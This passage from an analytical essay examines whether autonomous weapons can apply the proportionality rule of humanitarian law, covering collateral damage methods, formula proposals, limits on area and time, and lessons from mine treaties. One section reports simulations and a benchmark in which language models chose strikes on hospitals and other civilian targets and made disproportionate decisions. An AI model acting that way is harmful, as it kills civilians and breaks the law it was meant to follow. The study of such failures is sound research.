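- **Bring a human back in.** The weapon sends what its sensors detect to an operator, who judges proportionality and the remaining precautions. Sari thinks this is possible but will almost certainly slow the attack down.
- **Let the system assess.** The weapon itself compares the expected harm with the military advantage. Sari doubts that present AI systems can make the contextual and value-based judgements this requires.
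- **Have the weapon hold fire.** The weapon breaks off as soon as it detects that civilians or civilian objects may be harmed, so it never has to decide how much harm would be excessive.

Holding fire is the least technically demanding option, but Sari warns that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. He also notes that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to civilians. A weapon that held fire near every barn, power line and parked car would rarely fire outside deserts and the open sea. It would also need sensors that can detect people inside buildings, or instructions to treat every building as occupied.

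Harpy can do none of these three things because it senses only radar emissions and strikes without human confirmation. There must still be a fourth way to comply with the proportionality rule, which is to use the weapon only where and when no strike could be expected to harm civilians. Taken literally, Sari's argument would rule out using Harpy even over an empty desert, where there is no harm to weigh. In the fourth way, a person rules out the harm beforehand instead of relying on a sensor to detect it on arrival, so the attack is safe only while the area stays empty.

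## Whether proportionality can be computed

If a weapon may cause some civilian harm, either a person must decide beforehand how much would be excessive, or the weapon's software must decide at the time. Sari doubts that current software can do this. Several writers have tried to put the proportionality rule into a form a machine could apply, and armed forces already compute part of the assessment.

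### Three tasks in one rule

The philosopher Zając (2023), who is concerned with the ethical version of the proportionality rule, follows Amoroso in dividing it into three tasks: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Different people can perform these tasks, because a commander can base a sound judgement on figures that analysts or a computer have supplied.

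Software already helps with the first task, for example by predicting whether a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a bridge would bring down the inhabited building next to it. Zając describes this as physics rather than ethics, and notes that even critics of autonomous weapons accept that a machine could do a basic version of it.

No comparable method exists for estimating military advantage. The value of destroying a tank depends, for example, on whether it blocks a road that the attacker plans to use next week. Staff can often estimate how many people a strike will kill, but rarely how many it will save. Commanders lower in the hierarchy reason much more simply. A tank commander destroys an enemy tank because it is dangerous, or because the side that loses more tanks will eventually lose, and seldom knows how the shot will affect the campaign.

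The third task is the hardest because the two quantities have no common unit. People disagree even when both quantities are human lives. Zając describes an American captain in Afghanistan who was under fire and had to get two wounded soldiers to safety. After trying other ways to clear a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that an army may trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. That ratio would just permit the strike if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but not if six civilians had been inside. Most attacks are harder to assess because the advantage is something such as a gap in an air-defence system or a few kilometres of road.

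### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

The details of collateral damage estimation are often secret, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the general method in an instruction of 2009. Staff work through increasingly detailed checks and can stop as soon as one of them shows that no civilian building is at risk. In simplified form, the process runs as follows:

1. They confirm what the target is and look for homes, schools, hospitals and other protected buildings nearby.
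2. They draw a circle around the target that matches the reach of the available weapons, and check whether any of these buildings is inside it.
3. If one is, they repeat the check for a particular weapon, such as a smaller bomb with a narrower circle.
4. If the building is still inside, they consider other ways to deliver the weapon, for instance with a fuse that detonates it underground.
5. If that is not enough, they estimate casualties from the size of the building, the number of people usually in such a building at that hour, and the share of them the weapon would probably kill or injure.
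6. They compare the result with a figure set by higher command, called the non-combatant casualty value, to find out who may approve the strike.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a workshop of 500 square metres stands inside the circle. The reference table lists two people per 100 square metres by day, which puts ten people inside. If the weapon would kill three in ten of them, the estimate for a day strike is three deaths. If the table lists a single watchman at night, the estimate for a night strike is 0.3 deaths. This difference gives the commander a reason to wait until dark.

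This estimate is more dependable for the blast than for the number of people, which comes from a table about workshops in general. If displaced families moved into this workshop last week, the table's figure will be too low, especially at night. The basic calculation also leaves out indirect deaths, for example when a strike on a bridge cuts the power to a city and nobody can call an ambulance. To account for them, Zając would have staff load the locations of power stations, waterworks and hospitals into the weapon's memory, with restrictions on striking near them. That seems workable because these sites rarely move, although somebody still has to decide how many deaths to expect from a day without electricity.

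The non-combatant casualty value in the last step determines who must judge a strike, but it is not the legal test. Whoever makes the judgement still has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, a value of 35 could mean that a strike in an urban area needed approval from as high up as the US Secretary of Defense. A strike below that value could still be unlawful, since killing ten civilians to destroy an empty lorry could not be justified. A strike expected to kill forty might be lawful if it destroyed the headquarters directing a major offensive.

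In practice, a limit on the civilian deaths an officer may approve can come to be treated as permission to cause that many. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that early in the war in Gaza the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant marked by a system called Lavender, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examined each target independently, and that the army assessed harm and advantage for each strike. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

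Lavender produced recommendations and people approved the strikes, so no weapon was weighing lives. But if the reports are right, the case shows how a preset limit on civilian deaths may work under pressure. An officer with a limit of 20 and an estimate of 12 can approve the strike without considering what killing this particular militant would achieve, and a weapon with the same limit would have no way to assess that.

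### Writing the rule as a formula

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, whose later control framework came up earlier, have gone furthest in showing what a complete calculation would involve. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical system that takes over all the commander's legal tests. They write the expected harm to civilians as *IH*, the military advantage as *MA*, and the greatest tolerable ratio between them as *p*. An attack is proportionate if

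*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

To calculate expected advantage and expected harm, the system first lists the attacks it could carry out and predicts the possible results of each, with their probabilities. It then scores every result for advantage and for harm, which it learns to do from examples that people have scored. For each attack, it multiplies the scores by the probabilities of the results and adds up the products, separately for advantage and for harm.

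A hypothetical attack on a radar shows the arithmetic. Military advantage is scored from 0 to 10, and harm is the number of civilian deaths.

| Possible result | Probability | Advantage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar is destroyed and nobody else is hurt | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| The radar is destroyed and a house is damaged | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| The munition misses the radar and destroys the house | 10% | 0 | 10 |

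The expected advantage is 9 and the expected harm is 2 deaths, so the ratio of harm to advantage is about 0.22. With *p* at 0.25, the attack passes, but it would fail if *p* were 0.2. It would also fail at 0.25 if the people who labelled the examples had valued a destroyed radar at 7 instead of 10, because the expected advantage would then be 6.3 and the ratio 0.32.

Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit rules, so that a reviewer can see which test an attack passed or failed. They would let neural networks, whose workings are harder to follow, supply the inputs, and consider this acceptable because the law does not prescribe how a commander assesses harm and advantage. But the reviewer can inspect only a division and a comparison, while the contentious judgements are in the scores and in *p*. Commanders are legally expected to explain why they thought a target worth the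 danger to civilians, and a neural network's score does not give those reasons.

The choice of *p* also depends on how doubtful attacks should be treated. Zając cites writers who read "excessive" as forbidding only attacks whose harm clearly outweighs the advantage, so that close cases are lawful. The philosopher Adil Haque argues that, ethically, an attacker should refrain unless the attack is clearly proportionate. The first view calls for a high *p*, which would allow doubtful attacks, and the second for a low one, which would rule them out. Kwik and colleagues succeed in their aim of showing that a programmer could lay out the tests, but they propose no value for *p* and do not claim that the system is feasible.

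Their rule for choosing between weapons raises a similar problem, because it selects the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage, which may not be the one that kills the fewest people. A large bomb with an advantage of 10 and four expected deaths has a ratio of 0.4. A smaller one with an advantage of 7 and three expected deaths has a ratio of 0.43, so the system picks the large bomb. Under Article 57, whether the attacker should accept the smaller advantage to save a life depends on what is feasible, not on a ratio.

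In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter compares proportionality, which weighs military gain against civilian harm, to the principle of utility, which weighs pleasure against pain. He would adapt the methods Jeremy Bentham devised in the eighteenth century for scoring pleasures and pains, and have officials and programmers turn them into algorithms. He hopes states would take the opportunity to adopt a stricter standard than the present law. They might, but these algorithms too would need an exchange rate between lives and military gains, and states have never agreed on one.

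J. D. Wright, whose work Zając discusses, rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial instead of using numbers, which produces a grid of nine combinations. An attack is acceptable if the advantage is substantial and the harm marginal, but not if the reverse is true. Where both are moderate, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając observes that the dispute over what counts as "excessive" would become a dispute over what counts as "moderate". A commander may still find the grid helpful, but a machine would need exact boundaries for each category.

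### A price tag for each type of target

Zając thinks software would need human-level understanding to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, so he asks instead whether people can make that judgement early enough for a weapon to use it. No such judgement is needed where there are no civilians. For a particular target, such as a certain railway bridge, a general and their staff can decide in advance how many civilian deaths its destruction would justify. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and strikes only if the estimate is within that limit.

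He sees no moral difference between this and sending a pilot with the same instructions. The pilot, who wants the mission to succeed, might even skew the estimate so that the strike can go ahead, which software has no motive to do. The limit is valid only while the target keeps its value, which may be a day for a railway line but less than an hour for a house that the enemy is using as a strongpoint.

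His most ambitious proposal, like Schmitt's, sets a limit on civilian deaths for each type of military equipment. In a war of attrition, destroying a tank or an artillery piece nearly always weakens the enemy to some degree. Commanders would therefore decide every few days how many civilian deaths destroying a tank in a given sector of the front would justify, and the weapon would apply that figure to any tank it found there. Amoroso, who rejects the idea, calls such a figure a "price tag".

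In a hypothetical case, commanders set a limit of three expected civilian deaths for striking an enemy radar, and a munition finds a radar where a strike would be expected to cause two. In the morning, the radar guides a missile battery that is protecting an enemy offensive from air attack, and a reasonable commander might accept two deaths to remove that protection. By the afternoon, the battery has withdrawn, but the radar is still transmitting. The limit still permits the strike, though few commanders would kill two civilians to destroy a radar that has no missiles to guide.

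Both times, the munition compares an expected harm of two with its limit of three and strikes. Its estimate of the harm is accurate and it follows its instructions exactly, but the afternoon attack is unlawful on any reasonable view of the advantage. The formula of Kwik and colleagues would reflect the change if someone entered the new facts. With an advantage of 10 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, the ratio of harm to advantage rises from 0.2 to 2. But a munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect that the missiles have gone.

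Zając proposes basing the limit on civilian deaths on the lowest military value that the type of target could have. The weapon can't recognise when a target is especially important, so commanders should assume that it never is and count only the general benefit of wearing the enemy down. The limit for the radar might then be one death or none. The munition would rightly hold fire in the afternoon, but it would also hold fire in the morning, when a human commander might have approved the strike. Zając welcomes this lost opportunity because it makes autonomous weapons more cautious than people.

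Even the minimum is not guaranteed. He admits that destroying a tank achieves almost nothing if its crew has abandoned it or the enemy is about to surrender, and that a weapon will probably fail to recognise abandoned equipment. He replies that soldiers make the same mistakes, and that a human crew out of radio contact would also miss news of a surrender. This is persuasive for events nobody could foresee. But armies abandon vehicles in every war, and air-defence batteries move often to avoid attack, so a commander has to allow for both when setting the limit.

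Some critics object more fundamentally to assigning values to targets in advance. Wagner wrote in 2014 that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając replies that armed forces must be able to estimate this a few hours ahead, or they couldn't use torpedoes or artillery. Amoroso quotes the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, who says it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can name an exact figure, but thinks most people would accept that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive and that killing one usually isn't. He argues that if even such rough judgments were impossible, commanders and courts could not apply the proportionality rule at all.

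He is right about the extremes, but the weapon needs a single limit on civilian deaths, somewhere between one and a hundred. By his own account, reasonable answers to such questions can differ by a factor of ten or more. A cautious commander would have to choose from the bottom of that range, and with a limit of one death or none, the weapon will seldom strike when civilians are nearby. The safest limit is therefore close to a rule that the weapon may be used only where there are no civilians. A higher limit makes the weapon more useful, but it relies on a judgement that other careful people would reject.

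Defenders of computing proportionality compare it to medical triage, where hospital committees write rules in advance instead of relying on each doctor's intuition. The comparison supports having rules, but it gives less support for letting a weapon apply them unattended, because a doctor who applies a triage rule sees the patient and can report that the rule does not fit.

### How far people agree on the answer

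How serious these objections are depends on how much people disagree about real cases. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection* with an experiment on judgements of proportionality in war. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers. Laypeople also took part.

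The experiment tested whether experts give similar answers, change their answers when relevant facts change, and resist bias. Unlike laypeople, experts and officers adjusted well to changes in the relevant facts, but their answers were not very similar. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, reports that experts could not reasonably agree on how many civilians an attack may kill as a side effect. It concludes that this casts "serious doubt" on their ability to offer practical guidance.

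In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists, and also found that the participants' judgements responded to legally relevant facts.

People can respond sensibly to the facts and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Suppose one expert would accept two deaths to destroy a radar and five to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept ten and forty. Both recognise that the headquarters matters more. But software that learned from both experts, as the system of Kwik and colleagues learns from human labels, might settle near the average and accept six deaths for the radar, which neither expert chose and which is three times the first expert's limit.

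Labels based on past strikes would have another weakness, because knowing how an attack turned out may influence people's judgment of whether it was proportionate. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) describes an experiment designed to test laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience for this bias. If the people who label the examples have it, software trained on their labels will reproduce it.

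Such surveys are limited evidence of how people decide in war. Participants answer alone, from a short description, whereas a commander has staff, intelligence and usually a lawyer to consult. Discussion may narrow the differences between people's answers. But a programmer has to choose one number, and the studies give little reason to expect that another careful programmer would choose the same one.

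### What happens when language models choose the targets

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a description of a situation and reason about it in words, which might seem to avoid the problem. Drinkall tested three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, a single model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, from diplomatic messages to strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

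| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 |

A strike on a hospital or a refugee camp breaks the principle of distinction, so in these cases the models failed before any question of proportionality arose. Drinkall also used three real incidents to set a simulated casualty figure for each strike on a civilian target, or on one with both civilian and military uses, such as 10 deaths for a power station and 210 for a hospital. The models became more willing to endanger civilians over time, with the average figure rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

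The test is weaker evidence of whether a model could apply the proportionality rule, because none of the models had to estimate the harm or compare it with an advantage. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and there was no human group for comparison. Drinkall acknowledges the last two limits and presents the casualty figures only as a way to compare models. The differences between models are still informative, because an army's choice of model would affect how often the system proposed unlawful attacks.

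*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later test, comes closer to legal judgement. Its 136 scenarios are drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and include human shields, cultural sites and proportionality dilemmas. The researchers removed the names of countries and places, and experts in military law annotated each scenario. Among nine models, the share of legally constrained decisions that complied with the law ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models or withheld information. Asking the models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

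The best result is much better than the 2025 simulations would lead one to expect, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Even in that result, eight in every hundred such decisions were unlawful. The weak results matter more for weapons, because a munition that has to work without a radio link can't use a large model in a data centre. It would need a small or compressed model on board, working from incomplete information, and Li and colleagues found the models least reliable under these conditions.

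A high score also means agreement with the annotators. Agreement is a good measure in clear cases, such as whether a ward full of patients may be bombed, but a poorer one in doubtful cases, where the experiment by De Wijze and colleagues suggests that other experts might have marked different answers as correct.

### Whether advice changes the judgement

Taylor Woodcock, an international lawyer, argues that letting software advise while a person decides does not remove the problem. She distinguishes software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information, such as how many civilians are in an area.

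Woodcock considers the first kind unfit for its purpose. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases and assesses a new attack by how closely it fits them, but the law requires a judgment about the particular attack in its own circumstances. The assessment also requires someone to appreciate what a human life is worth, which she thinks a machine cannot do. In her view, asking whether machines would comply better than people overlooks part of what the rule requires. The law is meant to reduce harm by requiring a certain quality of decision, so a recommendation that happened to be right would not replace the commander's reasoning.

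Software that supplies information can influence a commander's reasoning about proportionality before it begins. A system that counts the civilians near a target might have learned from old records to treat armed men of a certain age as fighters. In a district where farmers carry rifles, it might report four civilians when there are twelve. The commander would then conscientiously weigh four deaths and reach the wrong answer. The error is hard to find because the system cannot explain its count, and people tend to trust such output, look for evidence that confirms it, and lose practice in making the estimate themselves.

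One can reply that human judgement is unreliable too. Experts disagree widely, and Zając adds that commanders tend to overrate the military advantage of the actions they favour and to value their own soldiers above foreign civilians. The lawyer Judith Gardam has argued that the vagueness of the rule mostly benefits the attacker. If she is right, a consistent calculation might protect civilians better than a commander's judgement.

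This reply is a strong argument against the view that keeping a person in charge is enough, but it does not show that the calculation is right. Consistent software repeats its mistakes in every strike, whereas a superior or legal adviser may object to a biased commander's decision. If disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt human judgment, it is equally a reason to doubt the software, because the same kind of people set its scores and limits.

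The reply supports using software only to restrain attacks. A computed estimate can stop an attack that a commander is too eager to make, for example by requiring a second review whenever expected deaths exceed a low limit. If the estimate is too high, the attacker loses time or a target. An estimate below the limit should not count as approval, because someone who knows the radar's military value that afternoon must still decide whether destroying it justifies two deaths.

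## Limits on targets, place, time and number of strikes

If none of the strikes a weapon could make would kill a civilian, nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. Some proposals therefore try to limit how armed forces use autonomous weapons instead of improving the judgement of people or software. If no human can judge each strike as it happens, the commander can reduce the number of possible strikes until one judgement, made before launch, covers them all.

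In the radar case, a munition that could attack any military vehicle within 300 miles might make thousands of different strikes, and no commander could consider them all. Suppose instead that it may attack only one type of radar, in a valley that drones have watched all morning, for fifteen minutes, with one warhead. There may then be only three or four places it could strike, and the commander can consider each one.

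The ICRC wants a new treaty to make such limits compulsory. Apart from the weapons it would prohibit outright, which are unpredictable ones and those that target people, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to:

- targets that are military objectives by nature;
- a limited area and a limited time;
- a limited scale, including the number of engagements;
- situations without civilians or civilian objects.

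People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it as far as feasible. If they can't, it would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise it.

Existing law already requires some of these limits, since Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon is unlawful if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. But states disagree about which limits follow from this, and the ICRC's list remains a proposal. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

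### What armed forces do now

According to the ICRC, armed forces already observe most of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

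The description fits Phalanx well but not mines, which the ICRC also counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Nobody supervises a mine in real time, and the ICRC acknowledges that armed forces have used mines much less restrictively. The account is also hard to check from outside because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

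The ICRC argues that its restriction on targets would mostly write present practice into law, and would work best if states agreed to it before anyone develops weapons for other targets. A treaty is still needed even if armed forces already limit themselves, because a voluntary limit is least dependable when a new weapon makes it inconvenient. Armed forces developed their present practice largely with defensive weapons, which protect a ship or base and so stay with it. The ICRC now sees the constraints loosening on where armed forces use such weapons and against what, while the weapons increasingly include loitering munitions built to attack.

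### Targets that stay lawful

Restricting a weapon to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, removes most of the uncertainty about whether a target will still be lawful when the weapon finds it, because such objects, unlike requisitioned trucks, are seldom turned over to civilian use. It also makes the weapon less likely to mistake other objects for targets.

Some uncertainty remains even with tanks and troop carriers. Some armies build ambulances on the same hull as their armoured troop carriers, so a target profile based on shape would match both, although the law protects the ambulance. A tank may be a war memorial. A tank also still matches its target profile after the crew inside has decided to surrender. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the proposed ban on weapons that target people covers those triggered by a person's presence,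 proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents a person. It would not cover a weapon that kills a surrendering crew by striking their vehicle.

The rule also forbids some attacks that would otherwise be lawful. For example, an enemy column might depend on a road bridge in an uninhabited desert. A commander could judge a strike on this bridge as easily as one on a radar, but the rule forbids using an autonomous weapon against it because it isn't a military objective by nature. The commander knows where the bridge is, though, and can send an ordinary guided missile instead. The disadvantage is greater when the enemy's supplies travel in civilian-type lorries, which move about and are hard to find without a weapon that searches. It is worth accepting because those lorries are also among the targets that a weapon is most likely to confuse with civilian ones.

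Not every government seems to agree on this limit. It was in the December 2025 version of the text under discussion in Geneva, but not in the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, arguing that without it and a ban on targeting people, the text does much less to address the specific dangers of autonomous weapons.

### Area, duration and number of strikes

A bounded area limits what the weapon can encounter. With recent images, a commander's staff can list every farm, road and transmitter in ten square kilometres, which they could hardly do for a thousand. The boundary has to be further from the nearest village than the warhead's effects reach, or a strike just inside it could hurt people outside. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues count payload, range and duration among the sources of danger, and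 warn that operators know less about what is happening around a weapon hundreds or thousands of miles away.

One safeguard is geofencing, which means programming a weapon to operate only within certain coordinates. It works only if the weapon locates itself correctly. An enemy who sends it false satellite signals may lead it out of the permitted area while its software still registers it as inside.

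A time limit leaves less time for the situation to change from what the commander knew at launch. It also reduces the number of people and vehicles that pass through the area while the weapon is searching. The weapon cannot search for longer than its fuel lasts, regardless of its software.

A cap on the number of strikes limits how much damage a mistake can do before somebody notices, though it doesn't make any single strike more likely to be right. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, but an army that launches fifty of them together can repeat the same mistake fifty times. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole operation, and the ICRC speaks of limiting the strikes in a single operation.

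A weapon's supply of fuel and warheads still limits it when its software fails, but a geofence may fail along with the software. This difference matters to a disagreement about unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC would prohibit. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. A munition that often mistakes boulders for tanks might be harmless in an empty desert, but their argument works only if something other than the unreliable software keeps it there. The ICRC also objects on legal grounds that a user who can't predict what a weapon will attack cannot direct it at a specific military objective, even if nobody is likely to get hurt.

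### How far the limits reduce mistaken strikes

An example with invented numbers shows how the limits work together. A munition searches for military vehicles in an area that 200 civilian vehicles cross every hour, and it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target. Assume it strikes everything it identifies as a target and traffic is spread evenly, so a quarter of the area has a quarter of the traffic. In the city, 20,000 civilian vehicles cross an area of the same size every hour.

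| Where and for how long | Civilian vehicles | Expected mistaken strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, whole area, two hours | 400 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Open country, a quarter of the area, half an hour | 25 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| City, whole area, two hours | 40,000 | 4 | 98% |
| City, a quarter of the area, half an hour | 2,500 | 0.25 | 22% |

In open country, searching a smaller area for less time reduces the expected number of mistaken strikes by a factor of sixteen, without any improvement in the software. In the city, the same restrictions still leave more than a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Engineers would have to reduce the error rate to one in a million to make two hours over the whole city as safe as two hours over open country.

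With a cap of one strike, the munition could still hit one civilian vehicle in the city, but not four. If it would also match two real targets during the two hours, four of the six expected matches would be mistakes, so its single strike would hit a civilian vehicle about two times out of three.

No legal rule sets which of these figures is acceptable. The ICRC would call activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The city searches seem to fit this description, while a chance of one in 400 probably does not. A chance of one in 25 is harder to classify. The ICRC says that users need to predict effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty", although its demand that every possible strike be lawful might seem to rule out even the smallest risk.

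The figures are also per launch. An army that makes a hundred launches, each with 0.04 expected mistaken strikes, should expect four mistaken strikes in total, as many as from a single launch over the city.

The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but often they won't be. The rate of one in 10,000 might arise because the munition never mistakes a car for a target but always mistakes one rare model of crane lorry for one. It would then make no mistakes on most days, but if a construction company sent twenty of these lorries down the road together, it would identify all twenty as targets. Munitions running the same software would share the fault, so launching more of them would multiply the damage without adding an independent check. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a malfunction can set off a chain reaction of several unintended engagements. A cap on strikes is most useful in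 cases like these because it limits the damage even when nobody foresaw the error.

Enemy deception can also make a weapon less accurate than it was in tests, because testers measure the error rate on objects that nobody has altered to fool it. An enemy might mount a radar transmitter on a civilian lorry, or paint its guns to look like farm machinery. The ICRC adds hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The rate of one in 10,000 may therefore hold for a week and then rise sharply once the enemy has worked out how the munition identifies targets.

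The sum also includes only civilian vehicles that the munition strikes by mistake. It leaves out civilians near a real target, such as a family in a car behind a tank, whose deaths the commander has to consider under the proportionality rule.

### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

States have used limits of this kind for more than a century to control weapons that are set off by their targets. In 1907 they agreed a convention on automatic contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. Drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and moored mines as soon as they broke loose. The convention also forbade states to mine an enemy's coasts and ports with the sole aim of intercepting merchant shipping. This rule was easy to evade, because a navy could nearly always claim another purpose.

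The design rule, which states set in 1907, required mines to become harmless once they broke loose. It was clearer, but it too depended on compliance. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish navy divers dealt with mines that had drifted across the Black Sea to waters near Istanbul. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. If the mines were still live after breaking loose, they did not meet the 1907 standard.

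States adopted a protocol on landmines and booby traps in 1980, soon found it inadequate and tightened it in 1996. The ICRC describes rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may remain operable. The strictest apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120.

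Most states decided within a year that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban the mines outright. A fence protects people only while somebody maintains it, and the army that built it may have retreated. More fundamentally, a mine reacts to any footstep in the same way, so limits on time and place could reduce the number of civilians who came near a mine but couldn't protect those who stepped on one.

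The ICRC credits the ban on anti-personnel mines with a vast decrease in the number of victims, but acknowledges that some military powers still refuse to give them up. In 2025, five European states that border Russia decided to leave the treaty. States have not banned anti-vehicle mines in the same way, and the ICRC relies on this difference when it proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and only restrict the rest.

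The analogy is limited because mines did so much harm largely by staying active for decades, whereas a loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours. The mine treaties therefore better support a ban on weapons that cannot identify whom they are about to kill than a ban on every weapon that strikes without a human decision. They also suggest that rules that require continued effort by soldiers, such as guarding a fence, tend to fail when the front moves.

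The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions relies on the design of the weapon instead. It bans munitions that scatter many small bomblets but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. Some artillery shells that release submunitions with their own sensors meet these conditions, and the ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. The treaty therefore already regulates, in effect, the design of one kind of autonomous weapon.

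An inspector can take such a shell apart and count what is inside, but can't tell beforehand whether a commander will fire it over a desert or a suburb. The number of warheads and the maximum flight time, both on the ICRC's list, are partly matters of design, which outsiders could check, but whether civilians are absent depends on each use. Even good design rules bind only the states that accept them, and Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States have not joined the cluster munitions treaty.

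### Making the weapon harmless afterwards

Self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation are ways to stop a weapon that finds no target or that its users can no longer reach. A self-destruction mechanism blows the weapon up, and a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. A weapon self-deactivates when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. This makes a good backup because no mechanism has to work at the right moment. The ICRC wants any weapon that people cannot supervise and switch off to have both a main mechanism and a backup, so that it stops working when it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for.

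Where a flying munition ends its search also matters. One that explodes at that point may be above a village, and one that falls without exploding may leave a live warhead in a field. It is safer to disarm the warhead first and bring the munition down in a place that the commander has chosen. These features do not help if the munition has already struck the wrong target, and the ICRC says that they do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

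### A weapon that holds fire

Sari's alternative to keeping the weapon away from civilians is to have it hold fire whenever it detects that a strike may harm them. Zając quotes Amoroso's remark that severe restrictions would make autonomous weapons a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry", but disagrees. He argues that a weapon barred from causing any non-negligible civilian harm could still attack most naval targets and almost all aerial ones. On land it could fight in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. The same aircraft could fly autonomously over the open sea and under human control near a town, so an army wouldn't have to buy it only for use in empty places.

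His argument is persuasive for ships and missiles. But much of the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza has been in or near towns and villages, where a weapon that followed this rule would seldom strike. An enemy who knew the rule could also protect a radar by parking it beside a school. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but enemies have more reason to do it if the weapon always holds fire. The attacker would then have to send a weapon under human control, so that a commander could weigh the radar's value against the danger to the school.

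As Sari noted, civilian objects are harder to spare than civilians. The law defines them as everything that is not a military objective, so almost any strike on land damages one. Zając suggests ignoring trivial damage, such as a felled tree in a dense forest or a pothole in a country road. That is sensible, since a pothole is not excessive damage when the strike destroys a tank. But the commander would still have to decide before launch which damage is trivial, which is a small proportionality judgement of the kind the rule was meant to avoid.

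The most serious drawback is that civilians' safety now depends on whether the machine can detect them. Take a hypothetical weapon with 100 opportunities to strike, 20 of them with civilians nearby. In open-air tests it detects civilians 95 per cent of the time, so it should hold fire in 19 of those 20 cases and attack in one. If the civilians are indoors in half of the 20 cases, and its sensors can't see through walls, it will attack in ten or eleven of them. If it also mistakes livestock for people in a tenth of the other 80 cases, the army loses eight lawful strikes.

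Having the weapon hold fire when it detects civilians works better as a second safeguard than as the only one. Suppose the commander chooses an area with a 10 per cent chance that civilians are near the target, and the weapon fails to detect them one time in twenty. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a strike with civilians nearby is half a per cent. But the second check adds almost nothing if civilians are hidden from both the surveillance drone and the weapon, as a family sheltering in a cellar may be.

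### Whether anyone can know that an area is empty

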